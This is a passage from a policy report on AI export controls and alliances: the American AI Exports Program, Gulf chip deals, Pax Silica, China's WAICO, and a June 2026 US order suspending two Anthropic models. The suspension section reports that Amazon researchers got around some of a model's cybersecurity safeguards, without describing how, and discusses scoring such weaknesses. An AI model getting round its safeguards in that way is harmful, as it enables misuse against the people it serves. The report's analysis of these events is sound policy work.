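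Groups selected for the American AI Exports Program may get faster export licences and introductions to foreign governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) adds priority access to federal credit, and describes the customers as "trusted foreign buyers". The selection criteria apply mainly to the sellers. Officials review each package's cybersecurity and safeguards against misuse, but the buying country does not have to regulate its AI developers. The programme therefore offers some of the benefits of an AI safety club without requiring the safety rules.

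The AI exports programme promotes American sales in geopolitical swing states, where extra American sales are most likely to displace Chinese ones. This could consolidate an American bloc, though the published terms let customers buy from both sides. The effect depends on how many of the sales would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to stop using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue without it.

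The Commerce Department selected the first 33 packages in November 2026, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The department scheduled a second round for 30 November, when companies could apply to pursue particular sales abroad.

### G42 and the Gulf deals

G42, the UAE's main AI company, had to choose between American and Chinese suppliers before the Diffusion Rule existed. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. American officials worried that advanced chips sold to G42 might help China, and in January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on the company. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese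 companies.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under a security agreement that the companies worked out in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The New York Times reported that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In return, G42 got the investment and a way to sell services that ran on advanced American chips.

G42's ties to China shrank while its ties to the United States grew, which is bloc consolidation at the level of a company. The UAE itself aligned less fully with the United States, joining BRICS in the same year and maintaining its trade with China.

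The larger chip deals came under Trump. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones. That November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. G42's approval came about 19 months after the Microsoft deal, so dropping Chinese suppliers had not been enough to get it a large allocation of its own.

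On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more favourable group of countries. G42 could now buy chips freely for at least nine months, and American companies no longer needed licences to equip their data centres in the UAE. The Wall Street Journal described the change as a reward for supporting the American war against Iran (*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, carried by Hindustan Times). Emirati forces had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles.

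The government's notice largely supports the report. Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* quotes the notice as crediting the UAE with "a key role advancing US interests" in the war. The notice also cites decades of cooperation against Iran, as well as trade and investment. The UAE became the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes. Membership in those regimes is the usual sign that a country has reliable controls of its own.

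The war was probably not the only cause. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips since the Biden administration. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser who controls G42, had also led a $500 million investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that earlier administrations had feared that chips sent to the UAE would leak to China, and that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the same status. The news reports do not cite better safeguards as a reason for the change. Another swing state could copy the UAE's data centre security, but it would struggle to play a similar part in the war.

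### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, the best chip of its previous generation, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The next month BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and could send China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers. Chinese buyers had to show that they had security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes.

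The Diffusion Rule would have capped chip sales to Poland, a NATO ally. A year later, China, the main US rival, could apply to buy much better chips than it had been getting, without having to change its foreign policy or its suppliers. The terms combined security checks with a payment, which makes them a little like Europe's carbon charge, although each sale still needed a licence.

According to press reports in January 2026, Beijing first told customs officers to keep the H200 chips out, then allowed a few large companies to buy some. Chinese officials wanted their companies to support domestic chipmakers. An AI club that offered China chips in exchange for accepting safety rules could meet the same reluctance, because a government building its own chip industry may not value the offer highly.

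### Malaysia between Huawei and Nvidia

On 19 May 2025, six days after the guidance against Huawei's chips, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of the chips by 2026. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited the plan as proof that Chinese AI systems were spreading abroad. Within about a day, Teo's office withdrew her remarks without explaining why. The trade ministry called the plan a private project that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei denied selling any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

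The timing of the retraction suggests that the Malaysian government feared losing access to American chips, but no public evidence shows that Washington threatened it. Teo may also have overstated a private company's plans. If pressure caused the retraction, it worked without any formal condition, because losing American chips would have hurt Malaysia far more than 3,000 Chinese ones could have helped it. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, which moved it toward the American position on smuggling, but it did not renounce Chinese technology in general.

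The next American rule still covered Malaysia. Before November 2026, the United States required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with Chinese parents, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). On 16 November BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted in all five. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, so ownership again matters as well as security.

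The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and restricted what data centres can do for Chinese customers. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Commerce could also impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

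A Malaysian data centre may now have to choose between renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and continuing to buy American chips. This condition concerns the data centre's customers, whereas the Diffusion Rule's validated-user conditions concerned its suppliers. However, BIS will consider licences case by case and smaller rentals remain unrestricted, so the rule still allows some business with Chinese companies.

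### Whether a supplier's loyalty is a security matter

Defenders of these rules would say that a condition can concern both allegiance and security. Inspecting a Huawei network switch today does not reveal what a future software update will do, and Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. If a data centre holds the weights of a frontier model, its operator has to consider which government could give orders to its suppliers. The same argument applies to engineers with unescorted access and to investors who can influence management.

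Chinese companies could not import the best chips into China, but they could rent them in data centres in nearby countries. An export control that ignored who the customer was would therefore stop very little. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the Diffusion Rule, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years. He thought that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

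Critics can accept all this and still object to how far the conditions go. Keeping Huawei switches out of a building that stores model weights protects the weights. But the Diffusion Rule also required a validated company to end its dependence on Chinese AI chips, even for unrelated work in another building. Security also can't explain why the rule put Poland in the middle group if a Polish data centre could meet the same standards as a German one. A rule limited to security would restrict suppliers according to what their equipment can access, and would let companies from any country apply on the same terms.

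The critics have the better case on country lists, but the defenders' case is stronger on equipment and staff close to the model weights. A club could keep a supplier condition only for the few data centres that hold frontier models and let members buy Chinese technology for use elsewhere. China would still object, because the laws its companies operate under would disqualify them. But a swing state could meet the condition by separating those data centres from the rest of its economy, whereas G42 had to remove Chinese equipment from its whole business.

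## Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group

Pax Silica is a US-led group of 26 countries and the European Union that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and no member has had to meet a safety condition to join. Governments choose whether to join, whereas Washington can impose its chip rules on other countries without their consent, so the group's growth is evidence about what other states will accept from an American AI coalition.

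### What members agree to

The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is short and non-binding. Its signatories want to work together on software, frontier models, networks, semiconductors, manufacturing, transport, mineral refining and energy. They also intend to cooperate on investment security, build trusted data centres and cables, and reduce "excessive dependencies" by buying from reliable suppliers. They object to overcapacity and dumping, two standard Western complaints about Chinese industry, but do not name China.

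The Declaration resembles a club agreement, with a benefit and an obligation for its members. Signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies that protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". But they promise no specific quantity of chips, and the text does not define a trusted partner or set out a procedure for admitting or expelling members. Nordhaus thought a club had to be able to exclude or penalise outsiders, and the Declaration gives its members no agreed way to do either.

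Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who created the group, has been more direct about its purpose. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) quotes him at a December 2025 briefing describing "a competitive edge so steep, so insurmountable" that no adversary or competitor could scale it. The group also has a defensive purpose. China does about 80 percent of the world's rare-earth refining, so China's customers would want other suppliers even if nobody were trying to keep chips from it.

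### How the group grew

The United States and six other countries signed the Declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The table lists all members as of November 2026.

| Date of joining | Members |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
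| February 2026 | India |
| March 2026 | Sweden |
| April 2026 | Finland, Philippines |
| May 2026 | Norway |
| June 2026 | European Union, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
| July 2026 | Italy |
| Date of signing disputed | Netherlands |

Published counts range from nine founders to 35 members. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* dates the founding to 11 December, the day the State Department announced the summit, and includes the UAE, which joined a month later. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* gives eleven signatories at the launch, but the group probably didn't reach eleven until around the following February or March. The figure of 35 in Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) is the number of governments that signed a separate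 statement on AI at the June summit. One of them, Bahrain, has not joined Pax Silica.

The June figures can be reconciled. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the State Department named ten new countries that week, which matches the table if the EU is excluded. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which is the table's total at the end of June without the Netherlands. Taiwan endorsed the Declaration's principles in a separate joint statement and is formally an observer, as are Canada and Estonia.

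Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* reports that the Netherlands signed in June and that Italy had joined by then. Counting either country would bring the number of June newcomers to more than ten. Italy confirmed in June that it would take part, but signed only on 31 July. The Netherlands had taken part since December 2025 as a non-signing partner. It is less clear whether the Netherlands has signed since, although The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed it as a member in June.

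More countries may join. Lithuania's foreign ministry proposed in August 2026 that the country do so, according to the Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), but Lithuania had not yet joined by November.

### Why India and the EU joined

The United States left India out of the first group, and some opposition politicians in India questioned why. India signed on 20 February 2026, during an AI summit it hosted in New Delhi. Helberg attended the signing, according to Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026).

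Indians disagreed about the purpose of Pax Silica, which their government had joined. The Carnegie Endowment found that the popular press presented it as a semiconductor group, and that some commentators called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department had always described it as mainly about AI. India had reason to want membership in either case. A year earlier, the Diffusion Rule would have capped its chip imports, and a member of the group might hope for better terms under any future rule.

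Joining Pax Silica did not protect India from the June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two American models, and India complained about losing access. India also stayed in BRICS, whose environment ministers met in New Delhi that August.

The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June 2026, two days before the group's second summit opened in Washington. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives three reasons for the decision: the need for secure silicon supply chains, new opportunities for European business, and the EU's own "tech sovereignty". The US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, was more confrontational in a statement carried by Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), promising "less dependence on adversaries" and welcoming the EU among "the world's most capable, aligned economies".

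The member states took months to agree. Startmag, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that they approved the decision only after American reassurances, and that eastern members asked for guarantees on AI chip supplies. Poland had reason to ask, since the Diffusion Rule had put it in the capped group. Europe needs Nvidia's chips, but American companies in turn depend on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and network equipment from Ericsson and Nokia. Some Dutch officials and companies worried that closer cooperation would bring further limits on ASML's sales to China.

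### The draft letter about choosing sides

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* reports the letter's main point, that membership of Pax Silica cannot coexist with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but China had founded WAICO, its own AI organisation, the month before, and Kazakhstan had joined both groups.

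A US official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, adds that the draft letter was undated and that Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change, so the letter may never have been sent.

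If Washington did adopt this position, Pax Silica would have an explicit alliance condition, and a state that joined one group would lose access to the other. The condition would still be narrower than the Diffusion Rule's demands on data centres, because it would cover only membership in a rival organisation. A country could comply and still buy Chinese equipment or run Chinese models. The condition would also be awkward to enforce against Kazakhstan, which the United States wanted in the group for its large mineral reserves.

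### Whether membership locks countries in

The French economist Julien Pillot thinks Pax Silica will make Europe permanently dependent on American technology. Freilich's *Pax Silica*, an article in an Austrian right-wing magazine, quotes his argument. If Europeans spend years building systems to American standards, each new system strengthens already dominant companies, until leaving would cost more than anyone will pay. This could happen without a binding treaty, because the data centres, cables and software that members buy would lock them in.

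The argument is plausible, but it applies to American technology in general. European companies relied on American chips and cloud services long before June 2026, and they would probably still rely on them if the EU had refused to sign. To show that Pax Silica made a difference, Pillot would need evidence that members bought more from American companies, or dropped more Chinese suppliers, because they joined.

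So far the group has probably done too little to have had that effect. Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, found few tangible results beyond the June statement. He reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and ask why it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean himself thinks it is the group best placed to preserve American technological leadership, so he had no reason to understate its achievements. He wanted the administration to announce specific investments, mineral purchase agreements or construction projects by the group's first anniversary in December 2026.

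The United States has announced $250 million for an investment fund, and officials have proposed adding money from SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE. The largest planned site is a 4,000-acre industrial zone in New Clark City in the Philippines. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said the United States had asked that the zone operate under American law and that American staff have diplomatic immunity. The Philippine government refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he had only wanted legal certainty for investors.

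That dispute gives Pillot's worry more support than the Declaration does. Pax Silica combines a vague common text with separate bilateral deals, a structure Bean calls hub-and-spoke. A member could give up very little by signing the common text and then accept much stronger obligations in a contract for a particular project, so anyone judging how tightly the group binds its members would have to read those contracts.

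### Indonesia and the shipping project

Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica, but the plans for one of the group's projects include it. The Panama Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project, or Pax Pass, would modernise ports, customs and shipping. The project starts in Panama because of the canal, and its second phase, according to Bean, includes India, some Latin American economies and Indonesia.

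The likely explanation is geography, since ships carrying minerals and electronics pass through or near Indonesia whether or not its government has signed anything. A shipping project that left it out would have a large gap. Bean also points out that real-time cargo tracking could help enforce export controls on minerals and AI chips. Washington has a particular interest in such enforcement in Indonesia, which now needs licences for advanced chips.

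A swing state can therefore get some of the group's benefits without joining. Indonesia, for example, can get better ports and remain free to choose its partners. This makes Pax Silica less exclusionary than its critics suggest, but it also weakens the incentive to join. A safety club would face the same problem if its founders needed an outsider's cooperation enough to give it benefits without membership.

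### Growth without a safety condition

The group's main text on regulation is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) that 35 countries and regions signed it at the summit of 25 and 26 June. The signatories support "pro-innovation" policies and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and scale AI. They also plan to explore jointly exporting their AI technology to partner countries.

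MLex describes this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which goes somewhat beyond the wording. The signatories do not rule out any particular law. A government could require developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and still reasonably claim to encourage innovation. But the statement does not address such tests, or any harm that AI itself might cause.

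The Declaration comes slightly closer, since its signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security. Elsewhere in both texts, though, "trusted" mostly describes partners, vendors, networks and supply chains. A developer from a trusted country using trusted chips could therefore still release an untested model.

A third text, the San Francisco Declaration, followed on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration, in which ten members agree on what they need to protect. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that it concerns sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The signatories are the same ten countries that had joined Pax Silica by the end of February. The EU is not among them, but they signed at a "Founders Retreat", so its absence doesn't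 show that it refused.

The signatories define sensitive technologies partly by the harm that their theft, unauthorised transfer or misuse could cause. The weights of a frontier model would fit this definition, and a safety club would also want rules to protect them from theft. The text also proposes five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience" and another on pro-innovation policy. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. If members ever want common rules on testing models, the security group would be well suited to writing them. The UAE has separately proposed a system for verifying where advanced American chips are and who is using them, which a safety club could also use.

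Pax Silica, an American-led bloc, is for now growing without safety rules. If its members eventually receive chips and investment without having to meet any, a separate safety club will have less to offer them in return for compliance.

Washington could solve this by making those benefits depend on safety rules. The Declaration would not prevent this, since it does not guarantee anyone chips. But 35 governments have endorsed pro-growth regulation at American invitation, and many would object if the terms changed after they signed. It would be easier to attach a safety condition to benefits the group has not yet handed out, such as money from the investment fund, than to take away access members already have. Even then, the condition would apply only to states Washington already considered trusted partners.

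## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two American models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

Officials justified the order by a safety concern, but it barred people by nationality, including citizens of America's Pax Silica partners as well as Chinese citizens. No foreign government could have got its citizens exempted by regulating AI well, testing models or dropping Chinese suppliers. The order is therefore relevant to any club offering models, which would have to promise that members who keep the rules also keep their access.

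### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had gone to about 200 organisations in about 15 countries, according to Japan's Daiwa Institute of Research (2026).

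Two days later, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not, and the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and complained that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

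Officials reopened access in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list covered more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". An Indian bank still could not use Mythos 5, although an Indian engineer at an approved American company could.

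Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what changed before the full withdrawal. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick notice of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic made all the published changes, and none depended on a foreign government's actions.

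The order's effect was less discriminatory than its wording. Americans also lost access to Fable 5, and everyone regained it on 1 July. Foreign organisations were worse off than American ones only with Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to give its international partners access to that model.

### A rule about a few countries, applied to all

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

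Lutnick feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Yet he required a licence for foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown considers unprecedented on these grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that foreigners under the rules include anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. People can sometimes change their status by moving to the United States, an option foreign states don't have.

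The department's power to issue the order is also doubtful. The models stayed on American servers, and users abroad only sent questions and received answers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. The best counterargument is that a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them, so access can transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review considers this argument strained, because BIS has also held that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

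### The case for acting within a day

The government's strongest argument is that consultation takes time and Fable 5 was already in public use. If a hostile intelligence service could use it for cyberattacks, a slow response might come too late to prevent damage. Officials had also worried about foreign access before Amazon called. The White House claimed that Anthropic had given Mythos to an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any threat of export controls.

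Officials also heard from at least five companies besides Amazon, and Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior officials described the export controls as a last resort.

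This sequence suggests that officials singled out foreigners more because of the legal tool they used than because they distrusted allies. They first wanted the models offline for everybody. When Anthropic refused, they turned to export controls, which apply only to foreigners. That explanation fits the 26 June decision less well. By then officials had had two weeks to decide who should get Mythos 5 back first, and they chose organisations based in the United States.

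The evidence for an emergency is also disputed. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, thought the response was "way out of line" with its contents. If Anthropic's finding is correct, the order denied allies an ability that Chinese users already had. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the government had assessed the risks itself, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that no such review was required.

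### How allies and swing states reacted

The European Commission warned within two days that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, then said that Europe was not a security risk, repeating the Commission's argument against the Diffusion Rule. She also urged the swift adoption of new laws to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

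The Commission had proposed those laws on 3 June, so the order publicized them but did not cause them. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the target is €422 billion in investment over a decade and that the financing is still unsettled. Only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. According to The Decoder, European researchers disagreed about whether to build more AI at home or to secure foreign access through contracts and trade policy.

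Britain is the clearest example of a state that could not earn an exemption. The order applied to Britain even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The member of parliament Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model.

Japan had arranged its access to Mythos with the US Treasury. On 2 June the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the government and some Japanese financial institutions would take part in Project Glasswing (Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026)). Two weeks later she wanted an official American explanation, but she did not consider a possible suspension a major issue at that early stage. She also worried that even three days of worldwide release might have increased the risks (Japan's Financial Services Agency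 (2026)), so her complaint was partly that Washington had acted too late.

India's government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy, and began planning infrastructure under domestic control, according to The Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times. TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) describes a more immediate risk for Indian banks, telecoms companies and public agencies, which is that the terms of access to a foreign model can change without warning after they have built essential work on it.

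S Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's technology ministry, raised the issue at the Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June. He said India wanted a reliable source of technology and "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". According to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*, he said the Americans replied that they would ensure access was not an issue "for trusted partners". Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports him as saying that the United States would not cut off access once it had provided it.

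The first promise depends on Washington continuing to trust India, while the second protects access India already has but does not entitle it to the next model. Helberg, who created Pax Silica, made neither promise in his quoted remarks. He spoke of sensitive discussions and a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing the models. The next day, Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to US-based organisations only. Krishnan's remedy was to have at least three or four trusted sources for important technologies.

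Governments still kept working with Washington. The EU joined Pax Silica while the order was in force, and three Gulf states signed the June summit's statement even though the order covered their citizens. Their anger at losing one model did not outweigh what else they wanted from the United States, including chips.

There is no measured evidence that the order moved users to Chinese or domestic models. The news reports quote politicians, officials and executives but give no usage figures. Any shift would also be hard to attribute to the order. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available. Americans also lost Fable 5, so they make a poor comparison group.

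### What the risk of a cut-off does to a club's offer

The invented example near the start of this report assumed that a club member keeps its access. Suppose instead that a swing state expects to lose access with probability p after complying at cost C. If the club imposes only a safety condition, the state can still deal with the rival. It joins if (1 − p)(V − s) exceeds C, where V is the value of club access and s is the overlap with what the rival supplies. For the state with moderate ties, V is 10, s is 4 and C is 3, so it joins if p is below 50 percent. For the state with strong ties, s is 6, so it joins only if p is below 25 percent.

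An alliance condition makes the same risk much harder to accept. The state must give up its dealings with the rival, worth R, so it joins only if (1 − p)V − C exceeds R. With R at 6, the state with moderate ties refuses once p reaches 10 percent. This assumes that the state cannot quickly return to the rival after a cut-off, which is realistic if it has removed the equipment and ended the contracts. A club that requires members to drop Chinese suppliers therefore has to be far more reliable than one that does not.

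The June order probably raised every foreign government's estimate of p, even though it lasted only 18 days. Lutnick could change his list at will, so those governments had little reason to lower their estimates again.

### Access by published test

A club could make access depend on published tests and advance notice, and some parts of such a system already exist. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it in a control-list category meant for such cases.

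Anthropic has proposed scoring weaknesses in safeguards on four measures: how far a weakness takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attack then needs, and how easily others could find it. Under such a scheme, Amazon's report would have gone to evaluators before anyone lost access. On Anthropic's evidence, the reported weakness would have scored low on the first measure, since other models could do the same things. But Anthropic drafted the criteria with its own dispute in mind, which is a reason to have independent evaluators do the scoring.

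For a model like Mythos 5, the club could publish what a foreign user must do to qualify, such as securing its facilities, checking who uses the model and reporting misuse. An Indian bank could meet these terms even though India's government thinks it is too early to regulate AI. A Chinese bank could in principle meet them too, though the club would have to decide whether to believe the bank's reports.

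Officials would still need to act quickly under rules of this kind. Thresholds go out of date as models improve, and publishing the evidence for a suspension could help attackers. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". One answer is an emergency power to suspend a model at once for all users, at home and abroad. The suspension would lapse after perhaps two weeks unless officials showed confidential evidence to evaluators from several member states. A mistaken suspension would harm Americans along with everyone else, which would discourage careless use of the power.

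Even without such rules, a system may develop from individual orders. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that enforcement decisions can accumulate into something like a rule before anyone has defined it or let the affected parties comment. This may already be happening. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary testing system. That gives American developers a reason to cooperate with Washington, but foreign governments still have no published standard for keeping their access.

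## China's governance plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and by November China counted 38 signatories. Any state can apply, and joining does not appear to oblige a government to regulate its AI developers or give up American suppliers.

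Critics of AI safety clubs expect a US-led club to push China into organising a rival group. China proposed WAICO, which might look like such a group, before any safety club existed. WAICO's announced work is also mostly about sharing technology and training, which members can do without cutting their ties to the United States.

### From the 2023 Initiative to the founding agreement

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023. In it, China asked governments to respect one another's sovereignty and to sort AI systems by risk and test them accordingly. China opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, as well as unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. It also supported United Nations discussions about creating an international AI institution.

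Researchers published the first proposals for AI clubs that year, but China had a more immediate reason to object to exclusive groups because the United States had begun restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on international help with AI skills and capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Guangming Daily (2026), a Communist Party newspaper.

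On 26 July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which released the Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, expected the new body to start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Vladimir Putin endorsed the proposal in February 2026, but TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that no country formally announced it would join until the treaty was signed that July.

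This order of events makes WAICO weak evidence about how China would react to a safety club. Pax Silica cannot have prompted Li's proposal, because it was launched almost five months later. President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program only three days before Li spoke, and China can hardly have planned an international organisation in that time. The American chip controls are a much more plausible cause. If they were the cause, WAICO shows that China organises other countries when it loses access to technology. A safety club might or might not restrict that access.

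Later American actions could still have helped China recruit members. The order barring foreigners from two American models came about five weeks before the signing. But Russia had already endorsed WAICO by then, and neither Russia nor Kazakhstan cited the order as a reason for joining.

### What the Action Plan recommends

Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text of the plan, which calls AI an international public good. Its 13 points are recommendations, with no penalties for ignoring them.

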